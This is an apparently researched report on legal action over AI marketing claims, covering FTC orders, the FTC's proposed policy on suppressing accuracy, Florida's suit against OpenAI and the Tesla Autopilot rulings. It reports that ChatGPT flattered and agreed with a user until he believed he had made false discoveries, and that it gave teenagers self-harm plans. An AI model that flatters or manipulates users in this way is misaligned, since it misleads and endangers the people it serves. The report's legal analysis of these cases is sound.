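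This calculation assumes that the rate is per summary. A rate per sentence or per medical fact would mean something quite different for a patient. The settlement addresses this problem by requiring Pieces to clearly and conspicuously define the metrics it advertises, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its figures.

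The settlement is a weak precedent in other respects. State law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). But Pieces said in a press release that this was not a financial settlement, according to Healthcare Dive. The agreement lasts five years, and Pieces can ask the state to end it after one.

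### Business schemes and "Active Listening"

Many of the other cases involve older kinds of fraud with AI in the sales pitch. Growth Cave said its software would "automate nearly 100%" of running an online course business, but according to the FTC, customers had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages themselves (DLA Piper, *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"*, 2026). The agency also accused Air AI of misleading small businesses about likely earnings and refunds. The proposed order includes an $18 million judgment and would ban the company from selling business opportunities (DiResta, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, 2026).

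Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms sold "Active Listening", an AI tool that supposedly picked up conversations from people's smart devices and used them to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the tool collected no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists bought from data brokers. In May 2026, the three firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000.

The customers in the Cox case were small businesses, and according to DLA Piper, seven of the FTC's last eight AI-washing cases involved claims made to businesses. State consumer statutes often don't cover business buyers, so the FTC may be more useful to a company that bought an AI product because of a false claim than to an ordinary subscriber with a state-law remedy.

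### What the orders changed

An order usually requires the company to have good evidence before it makes the same kind of claim again. Workado's order is unusually detailed. The FTC's *Decision and Order in the Matter of Workado, LLC* requires the company to have sufficient and recent enough evidence each time it repeats a claim about how well its detectors work. Workado must keep its test data and protocols, and document what it did to stop training data from leaking into the test. It must also keep its reasons for thinking that the test data suits the product's expected use. This last requirement directly addresses the fault in the 98 percent claim.

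Workado must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims, and FTC staff may pose as customers to check on the company. The order lasts 20 years, with compliance reports due after the first year and for three years after that. accessiBe's order also lasts 20 years, according to Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims*. Evolv's order is a permanent court injunction that requires the company to create records for ten years.

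| Company | Payment | What customers received |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | None | An email about the settlement |
| DoNotPay | $193,000 | A notice, with the money going to consumer redress |
| Evolv | None | A right for some schools to cancel |
| IntelliVision | None | No refund |
| accessiBe | $1 million | Possible refunds |
| Pieces (Texas) | None | Definitions of advertised metrics, or an outside audit |

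None of these settlements requires a company to improve its product. Evolv's comes closest to a safety measure, because a school that had lost confidence in its scanners could stop paying for them. The terms, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), gave schools 60 days to cancel contracts made between April 2022 and June 2023. They excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying and schools that had bought 15 or more scanners. Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel.

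In 2023, before the FTC's order, Evolv added a more sensitive setting to its scanners, a product change the FTC did not require. Evolv warned schools that the scanners would still miss some knives, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff.

A company that wants to keep advertising its product's accuracy must test the product under realistic conditions, and may find and fix faults as a result. It can also stop mentioning accuracy. Two privacy and AI policy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's detector, and one of them also wanted Workado to publish the tool's accuracy on its website. The agency refused, saying that the order already addressed the conduct in the complaint. In the email that Workado must send to customers, the company cites its old 98 percent claim and admits that the FTC found no proof for it, but does not give the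 74.5 or 53.2 percent result.

The FTC appears to have considered a stricter order against Workado. The *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement to post a summary of the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim, but the final order does not include it. Such a summary could have let Workado's buyers compare the test with their own use of the product, much as a good model card does.

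### Why the payments are small

The FTC used to ask federal courts for refunds directly, under the section of its statute that allows injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section does not authorize the agency to collect money. The ruling overturned an award of about $1.3 billion against a payday lender. The FTC brought its case against Evolv under the same section, and the order contains no payment.

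The agency can still seek money from a company that breaks a specific rule, such as the rules on telemarketing and business opportunities. This is one reason sellers of get-rich schemes face much larger judgments than sellers of inaccurate software. These judgments can be hard to collect. The FTC obtained a $15.7 million judgment against FBA Machine, which had promised income from AI-run online shops, but suspended part of it because the defendants could not pay.

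For an ordinary deceptive claim, the FTC must take the slower route of obtaining an administrative order and then bringing a second case in court. Companies such as DoNotPay and accessiBe paid because they agreed to. A well-funded company that believed in its product could refuse, and would mainly risk an order about its future advertising, with penalties only if it broke that order.

### The Rytr reversal

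In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to American AI leadership. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC still finalized its order against Workado in August, so the plan did not end the agency's cases over false claims.

In December 2025 the agency canceled its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews in bulk. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first FTC action to implement the plan. In 2024, under its previous chair, Lina Khan, the agency had concluded that the review feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers deceive people with fake reviews, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*. The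 order banned Rytr from offering any review-writing service, and the agency's two Republican commissioners dissented from it.

When the FTC reconsidered, it found that its complaint had not described a violation of the law. It had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that Rytr's product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or should have known that its users would break the law. Mufarrige said the law does not allow the FTC to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

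The FTC's 2024 order against Rytr was rare in restricting what an AI product could do, and the agency later withdrew it. DiResta describes the current policy as a "dual approach", with less enforcement against AI tools themselves and continued enforcement against false claims about them. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on undisclosed design choices that make AI output less accurate.

Under this distinction, the FTC is unlikely to act against a lab just because criminals could use its model to write malware. But if the lab advertises that the model refuses such requests, and it often does not, the agency can treat the advertisement as an ordinary false claim. A supplier can also be liable for another company's deception. The FTC charged the two smaller firms in the Cox case with giving Cox misleading marketing materials to use on its customers. A lab that gave resellers misleading accuracy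 figures could face the same charge.

### No case against a frontier lab

None of the enforcement actions that DiResta reviewed in August 2026 was against a frontier lab (a developer of the most advanced general-purpose models). The FTC has mostly pursued companies with narrow products and little or no testing behind their claims. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish many test results, so the FTC would find it harder to argue that they had no evidence for their claims.

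The FTC could make a better argument based on its Workado case, because Workado also had a published score. It would have to show that a lab used a result from one set of conditions to sell a model for use under another. That argument might apply to OpenAI if it used GPT-6 Astra's "maximum at any effort" scores to sell subscriptions that run at lower settings, although OpenAI's note about the conditions would help its defence. Workado must now keep records of how it tested its product and why the test suits the product's use. Reuel and Hardy found similar information missing from parts of OpenAI's system card.

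The FTC may have asked a lab for its evidence even though there is no public case. In its 1984 statement, the FTC said it would request substantiation from individual companies privately and would rarely make an investigation public before completing it.

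## Does advertising a chatbot as reliable create a duty of truthfulness?

The makers of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok advertise them as helpful and reliable but rarely state an error rate. In the summer of 2026, two official actions tried to attach legal consequences to such advertising. On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI, alleging in part that it presented ChatGPT as safer and more dependable than it is. A month later, the FTC proposed to treat a company as deceptive if it secretly builds a chatbot for a purpose other than giving users the answers they want. Neither theory would make every false answer a violation.

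### A promise about what the model aims for

In December 2025 President Trump directed the FTC to explain the legal effect of state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". On 1 July the agency proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in response. Commissioners voted 2-0 to seek public comment (FTC, 2026).

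According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the FTC bases its argument on companies' marketing, quoting OpenAI's statement that "we're working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable", Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure", and the slogan "Grok is your truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC infers from such statements an industry-wide promise that AI systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". It says consumers rely on this promise, citing a figure that they accept AI answers without checking them more than 90 percent of the time. It concludes that a company probably misleads its users about something material if it steers a model towards a goal they did not ask for and would not expect.

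The law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) lists the FTC's examples: adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology, building in "equity" goals, and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. The company's motive is irrelevant. The FTC accepts that models balance several aims, such as brevity and clarity, and that a user may want something untrue, such as a story. It also excuses errors caused by the technology's limits, but a company could still be liable for overstating how rare those errors are.

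The proposal would therefore create a duty to be honest about a model's aims. If a chatbot was wrong half the time, its maker could still comply by trying to get the answers right and not claiming greater accuracy. But secretly tilting the answers on one subject could break the rule, even if the chatbot was nearly always right.

It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot's falsehoods result from a design choice or a technical limit. A developer that rewards a model for confident answers will get more confident falsehoods, even if nobody at the company wanted them. The FTC would need internal records to show what the company had rewarded in training and what it knew about the results.

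The Federal Register still listed the FTC's policy statement as a proposal at the end of August, a month after the comment period closed. Even a final version would have limited force. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, describes a policy statement as normally the least binding guidance an agency can give, so the FTC would still have to persuade a judge in an actual case.

### Did the companies promise anything?

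The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre, doubts that chatbot marketing contains a promise definite enough to enforce. OpenAI states that "accuracy will never reach 100%", and the terms of Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Grok all warn that outputs may be wrong. ICLE thinks the term "truth-seeking" is probably puffery. No major company claims perfect accuracy or complete neutrality, so ICLE sees little reason to think that a reasonable consumer expects either.

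The best reply is that the warnings and the alleged promise concern different things. Users who read that answers "may not always be accurate" learn that the model can fail, but not that the company trained it to give worse answers on a particular subject.

That reply works only if consumers took the marketing as a promise about the model's aims, and the FTC has little evidence that they did. Sayyed (2026) points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the FTC needs outside evidence, such as consumer surveys, for an implied claim this far from the wording of the advertisements. Instead, the FTC has combined the slogans of several companies into one promise. The 90 percent figure, from a Forbes article, may show that people rely on chatbots, but they could do so while expecting a chatbot to balance accuracy against safety, legality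 and tone.

The FTC could fill this gap by surveying people who had seen one company's advertisements and asking what they thought the chatbot was designed to do. Sayyed also suggests that the agency use its power to demand information from companies before it finalizes the policy, to find out whether the steering it describes happens at all. With that evidence, the agency would have a reasonable case against a company that advertised politically neutral answers and trained its model to favour one side. Its case against "Meet your thinking partner", another line the agency quotes, would be much weaker.

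### Who decides what is accurate?

The Cato Institute objects that the theory would make the government an arbiter of truth. It contrasts the proposal with the precedents the FTC cites, in which companies had claimed without a scientific study that a product prevented disease, charged people without their consent, or hidden fees. Investigators can check for such conduct in a way that they can't check whether a chatbot gave the best answer to a question about immigration or gun control. Cato asks whether the FTC could also have sued Fox News over its old motto, "Fair & Balanced". It adds that a later commission with different politics could use the same power against different answers.

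A defender of the proposal could answer that a deception case compares what a company said with what it did, so the FTC would not need an official view on immigration. If a company advertised that its model followed the evidence but told the people who grade the model's answers to mark down correct statements on some subject, those instructions would prove the case. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from a Washington think tank, argues that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue because people use them for financial, legal and medical decisions. The Constitution also protects false advertising much less than other speech. ICLE considers chatbot answers protected speech but accepts that the FTC can pursue concrete falsehoods in marketing.

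The FTC weakened this defence in its own draft. Its examples of improper steering all involve causes associated with the political left, as Sayyed notes, and its evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is a single Fox News account of an Anthropic employee's remarks. Sayyed would limit the theory to things a court can verify, such as whether a model followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was not supposed to use. This limit would remove most of the basis for Cato's objection, but it would also prevent the FTC from policing much of what it wants to, because the theory would no longer cover slanted answers to contested questions.

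### Colorado and the claim to override state law

The proposal names Colorado's revised AI Act, enacted in May 2026. The FTC reads the Act as making AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products, and so as encouraging them to alter their models' answers. The FTC says a company that does this without telling users may be deceiving them, and that complying with state law is no excuse. It also argues that federal law displaces a state law that requires such deception.

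ICLE finds this last step weak. Congress has let state consumer statutes operate alongside the FTC Act for decades, and the main precedent the FTC cites concerned natural gas regulation. Federal law displaces a state rule if a company cannot obey both. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), for example, state law required generic drug makers to change their warning labels, and federal law prevented them from doing so on their own. ICLE knows of no state AI law that creates such a conflict. A company in Colorado could adjust its model and tell users about the change, and the FTC itself says that an adequate disclosure prevents deception.

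The FTC could reply that a disclosure prominent enough to satisfy the agency would drive customers away, so the state law would in effect punish companies for being honest. Sayyed answers that companies could still make the disclosure, even if it is burdensome. A state law that required the change and also banned the disclosure would create a true conflict, but the FTC has not identified one. The FTC's narrower point, that obeying a state law does not excuse a deceptive claim, is sound, and Sayyed accepts it. Spencer Fane warns that a future administration could use the broader theory against state laws that the present one likes.

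### Would undisclosed safety training count?

A lab that trains a model to withhold dangerous information also steers it away from what some users want. The FTC exempts cybersecurity measures and refusals to produce content that the Constitution does not protect. Sayyed says these exemptions may be sensible policy but do not follow from deception law. An undisclosed safety rule steers a user with a legitimate question in the same way an undisclosed political rule does.

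The Cato Institute cites the case of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which Anthropic re-released with stronger classifiers after the Trump administration blocked its use over security concerns. The classifiers are filters that detect requests on dangerous topics, which the system then sends to less capable models. Cato thinks the proposal would make this rerouting look deceptive. The exemption for cybersecurity would probably cover questions about hacking. It is less clear that either exemption would cover questions about dangerous pathogens, because most published biology is lawful speech.

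How the safeguard works should also matter. A user who gets a refusal knows the answer is missing and can look elsewhere. If a system gives a weaker answer without saying so, the user may assume it is the best the model can do. Silently weakening answers fits the FTC's theory much better than refusing does, even if the lab had an excellent reason for it.

Disclosure would cure either one. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which reprints part of the FTC's text, says a company must make clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of the ones consumers requested or would expect. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and a more surprising practice needs a more prominent notice. For a hidden downgrade, the obvious disclosure is a chat message saying that a less capable model answered because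 of the subject. The message would tell attackers that they had triggered a filter, but the lab would not have to explain how the filter works.

Sayyed proposes a rule that would protect most safety training without special exemptions. An undisclosed objective would be unlawful only if consumers demonstrably expected something else and the difference was material. Most people probably expect a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb. It would be harder to show that they expect it to degrade its answers to a biology student's questions without saying so.

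### Florida's case against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General relies on a more conventional theory, that OpenAI's advertising does not match its product. Besides the farming campaign, the complaint describes advertisements in which a family tamale business uses ChatGPT to write code, set prices, diagnose mechanical problems and deal with staff. It also reproduces social media posts that present ChatGPT as useful for managing one's health, and another, aimed at parents, that reads "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default".

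Florida's complaint also quotes Altman's "Ph.D. level experts" remark, but the most definite performance claim it quotes is from OpenAI's 2025 announcement of ChatGPT agent, a version that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said the agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks. The complaint cites no data science test that contradicts this.

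The state pleads ten counts. Four come under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and cover unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deception and the collection of young children's data. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. All except the fraudulent misrepresentation count also name Altman personally.

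In its deception count, Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, adequately tested and capable of complex tasks. It also alleges that ChatGPT's emotional language and use of "I" falsely suggest that it has human characteristics. On testing, the state alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and cut safety evaluation from months to one week.

The fraud count is much narrower, covering only safety for teenagers. Florida alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for them. Fraud ordinarily requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading, so "should have known" fits the negligence counts better.

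Unlike the FTC, Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation without first obtaining an order against the company. Under the state's statute, a violation is willful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. The total penalty would depend heavily on whether a court counted violations by advertisement, by user or in some other way. The state is also seeking damages and an injunction barring the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them.

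One of Florida's allegations fits the FTC's theory better than the FTC's own examples do. The state says OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users so that they would keep talking, which gave the company more data and subscribers. It describes the case of Allan Brooks, who had not completed high school. Over several weeks, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a historic mathematical discovery and broken modern cryptography. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent.

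Few users would have expected OpenAI to deliberately trade accuracy for engagement, but one man's conversations cannot show that the company intended to do so. OpenAI has admitted that a version of GPT-4o was "overly supportive but disingenuous", but it could argue that this was an unwanted effect of training that it tried to correct.

### Do the error studies test the advertised uses?

As evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites a study by the BBC and other public broadcasters in which AI assistants misrepresented the news 45 percent of the time. That figure covers several assistants and includes every answer with at least one significant problem of any kind. About 31 percent of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and about 20 percent had major accuracy problems. Google's Gemini did far worse than the others, which raised the average.

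The study has little bearing on whether ChatGPT can help run a farm. It is more relevant to OpenAI's claim about citations in deep research, because sourcing was the most common fault. That relevance is still limited, because the broadcasters tested ordinary news questions, and deep research is a separate function that searches for much longer.

The state also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and quotes several conspiracy theories from it. Users had chosen to share these conversations by public link, so the sample may not be typical. The Post found that ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but "yes" is often the right answer. The quotations prove that ChatGPT can produce wild falsehoods, but they don't show how often it does. Courts have also fined lawyers between $1,000 and $10,000 after ChatGPT invented cases for them, but those fines don't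 show how often this happens either.

Florida's best evidence concerns health, although the complaint describes it loosely. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios. Some used one of three language models, including GPT-4o, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The people with a model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than the control group. The models identified one in about 95 percent of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly.

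Florida summarizes this as the AI misdiagnosing people just as often as they misdiagnose themselves, but the models could usually name the condition. The failure came in the conversation, where people left out symptoms or did not pick up the right suggestion. OpenAI could cite the 95 percent figure to support its advertising. But its posts show ordinary people managing their health with ChatGPT, and the lower figure is the relevant one for that use. Workado's advertising had a similar fault.

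To disprove OpenAI's claim of "safe by default", Florida needs tests of the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI was offering when it made the claim. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and obtained detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-harm from ChatGPT. This directly tested whether ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, but the group published its results that August, the month before OpenAI introduced parental controls. Another study Florida cites, by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark, pooled results from several chatbots, so its percentages are not rates for ChatGPT.

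The state would have a stronger case if it tested the advertised tasks. It could give farmers photographs of diseased crops and see how often they reach the right diagnosis with ChatGPT's help. It would also have to show how viewers understood the advertisement. Few would expect ChatGPT to be right every time, but many might reasonably expect it to do better than they could alone.

Anyone who claims that an advertisement caused an injury or death would have to prove that the victim had seen it. Florida connects the health advertising to the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who, according to a lawsuit by his parents, combined kratom with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax after ChatGPT told him it was safe. The state does not allege that Nelson had seen any of the advertisements, but its deception count does not depend on that.

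### What "can make mistakes" protects

OpenAI warns users near ChatGPT's text box that the chatbot can make mistakes. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a state trial court in Georgia gave considerable weight to warnings of this kind. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received the false answer that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

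The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen the general warnings, and ChatGPT had told him that it could not open his link and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. He established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. The court also found that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, partly because the company had worked to reduce errors and warn users about them. Finally, it held that Walters had no recoverable damages.

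The Georgia decision gives OpenAI only limited help against Florida. The court asked how one experienced user understood one answer after several specific warnings. A court hearing a deception claim asks what ordinary consumers understood from an advertisement, often before they had opened the product, so even a clear notice inside the product may come too late. If nine in ten users do not check the answers, that also suggests the notice has a limited effect on how people use the product.

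OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" is most useful against a claim that the company promised perfection. It is much less useful against a claim about how often ChatGPT errs, because "can make mistakes" is equally true of a chatbot that errs once in a thousand answers and one that errs once in three. The notice also gives little warning of danger. A parent who reads it would expect some wrong homework answers but would not learn that ChatGPT might help a child plan self-harm. A notice with measured error rates for the advertised tasks would protect OpenAI better, but the company would need evidence for those rates.

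## What did the cases over Tesla's self-driving claims decide?

Tesla warned its customers more specifically than OpenAI does. It sold driver-assistance software as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), and said on its website and in its manuals that the driver had to supervise the car. California's vehicle regulator still found both names misleading, and a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a death. FSD buyers have done worse in court, largely because they have to show which of Tesla's statements each of them saw.

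Carmakers' claims about automation are easier to check than most claims about AI because the industry has a common scale. SAE International, a standards body for engineers, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the system drives in limited conditions and the driver takes over when asked. At Level 5, it can drive wherever a person could. California treats a car as autonomous only at Level 3 or above. Autopilot and FSD were Level 2 systems, so a name that implied a higher level was wrong by the industry's scale.

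### California's case against the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state and can suspend a licence over misleading advertising. It began investigating Tesla in 2021, filed accusations in 2022 and amended them in November 2023. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the agency objected to the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to Tesla's statement that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

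Tesla's main defence was that its website disclosed that the features required an attentive driver and did not make the car autonomous. The DMV had already argued in its first accusations that a disclaimer does not cure a misleading name by contradicting it. Tesla also argued that the agency had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had waited too long to object, and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). In June 2024, an administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the companies they regulate, refused to dismiss the case. The ruling did not address whether the marketing was misleading, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) notes.

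After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge found the name "Autopilot" ambiguous. The word has an accurate meaning, since pilots supervise the autopilot in an aircraft, but a reasonable person could also take it to mean that the car did not need their constant attention. The judge placed Tesla in "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies that use ambiguity to mislead while keeping some deniability. The judge found the name "Full Self-Driving" false, and the news site Electrek quotes the judge as calling it "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

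The judge did not require proof that anyone had been misled or harmed, because the DMV may act to prevent deception. The FTC follows the same rule. Under it, Tesla's public reply that no customer had come forward to complain was not a defense (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*).

In a proposed decision of 20 November 2025, the judge recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and to sell cars in California for 30 days each. The judge saw no reason to expect Tesla to change the Autopilot name without that threat. On 16 December the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the suspension of its dealer licence would begin.

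In *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026), the California DMV announced that Tesla had complied and stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so it would keep both licences. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" before the hearing, and the DMV accepted that change. Tesla therefore had to give up the name the judge had found ambiguous, but could keep most of the name the judge had found false. Buyers may not learn much more from the new name than they did from the old name and its disclaimer, although "Supervised" now appears wherever Tesla prints the name.

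Tesla also sued the DMV to overturn the finding, in a complaint dated 13 February. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, Tesla says the agency never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars could drive without a person at the wheel, and it repeats the argument about delay. Electrek, which is sharply critical of Tesla, reports that a poll by Tesla's own expert found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. If that is right, the poll damages Tesla's case, because in false-advertising suits between competitors, US courts have often found it enough that about a fifth of consumers surveyed misunderstood the claim. The suit appears to be pending still.

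### Did the cars change?

The DMV's decision concerned names and descriptions. It did not require Tesla to change how its cars drive or check that the driver is paying attention.

In January 2026 Tesla withdrew Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*. It also stopped selling FSD for a single payment of $8,000 and now offers it only by subscription, at $99 a month. Electrek suspects that Tesla was steering owners towards the paid product as much as satisfying the regulator. The subscription also has a legal advantage for Tesla, because subscribers pay for what the software does this month, while people who bought FSD outright paid partly for Tesla's promise that the car would one day drive itself. Tesla can stop making that promise to new customers,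 but earlier buyers can still try to enforce it.

Changes to Tesla's driving software came instead from federal vehicle-safety law, which lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) demand a recall over a safety defect whatever the company has said in its advertising. In December 2023, after NHTSA found that Autopilot's checks on driver attention might be inadequate, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them software with more warnings for inattentive drivers. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas after linking FSD to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. The investigation focused on cars that ran red lights or drove into opposing lanes.

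The DMV's case may have improved safety, because a driver who no longer thinks the car is on autopilot may watch the road more closely. But the agency published no measurements of whether drivers behave differently, so this benefit is a guess.

### What did the jury in Benavides v. Tesla decide?

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible.

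Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's compensatory damages at $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums are Tesla's one-third share of the roughly $129 million in harm that the jury estimated, and the jury assigned the rest to McGee. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which is more than four-fifths of the $243 million total.

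The verdict rests on defective design and failure to warn. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed the crash entirely on McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator and overriding the car's cruise control, and said that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented it. Judge Beth Bloom removed the negligent misrepresentation claim, the one most directly about Tesla's statements, before the trial, so the verdict did not find that "Autopilot" was a false name.

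The jury still heard a good deal about Tesla's marketing. In closing arguments, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said that Tesla's decision to use the word "Autopilot" at all showed its willingness to mislead people (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*). Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla later argued it was unfair to show the jurors Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, and that the judge rejected this argument.

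Advertising can matter in such a case even if nobody sues over it. Under Florida law, a jury may find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the Florida Supreme Court recognized in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that manufacturers do much to create those expectations through their marketing. A warning in a manual may also be inadequate if the company's advertising encourages people to ignore it. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Punitive damages depend on how blameworthy the company was, and a jury that thinks a company oversold a dangerous product is likely to award more. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can say how much of the $200 million is due to Tesla's marketing.

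The two victims had not bought a Tesla, so a warranty or consumer fraud claim would have been of little use to them. Product liability protects bystanders, even if they never saw an advertisement. Tesla's marketing was relevant because of what it might have led the driver to believe.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, but it has settled at least four other Autopilot crash suits since the verdict, by Electrek's count. Its appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

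Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects to what the business lobby sees as a new duty for carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. If the court accepts the Chamber's argument about design, the marketing evidence may not be enough to uphold that part of the verdict, because the plaintiffs no longer have a separate claim about what Tesla said.

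Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, also took Tesla's side, five weeks after suing OpenAI over its advertising and the design of ChatGPT. With Alabama and Georgia, Uthmeier asks the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial, or failing that, to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The effect of this cap depends on whether it is calculated from Tesla's share of the compensatory damages or from the full $129 million. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would reduce the punitive award by $72 million. Three times the full amount is $387 million, well above the current award, so the cap would not reduce it.

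### Why the buyers lost their class action

Thomas LoSavio, a California buyer, paid $8,000 in early 2017 for two Tesla software packages, including $3,000 for Full Self-Driving (FSD). His case, which began in September 2022 as several suits, is about the cars' hardware. From October 2016 Tesla said all its new cars "have the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", implying that they lacked only software and regulatory approval. In 2024 Musk told investors the company would have to upgrade the computers in some FSD buyers' cars.

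The court dismissed the buyers' warranty claims in May 2024 but allowed claims for fraud, negligence and breaches of California's consumer statutes. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead as a class action. Most of the reasoning in her *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) concerns whether the buyers had all seen the same claim. California law lets a court infer that class members relied on a statement, without proof from each of them, if the statement was material and the company made it to the whole class, as with a label on a package.

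Tesla had no label of this kind and ran no television campaign. But it sold only directly to customers, and its Autopilot web page carried the hardware claim from October 2016 until August 2024. Lin reasoned that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the software would have read the page that described it. Tesla countered with traffic figures showing that in December 2019 about 14,000 of the site's more than 11 million visitors, or roughly one in 800, visited the Autopilot page. Lin gave this little weight because most of the site's visitors were not buying FSD. Neither side had the useful figure, which was the share of FSD buyers who had opened the page.

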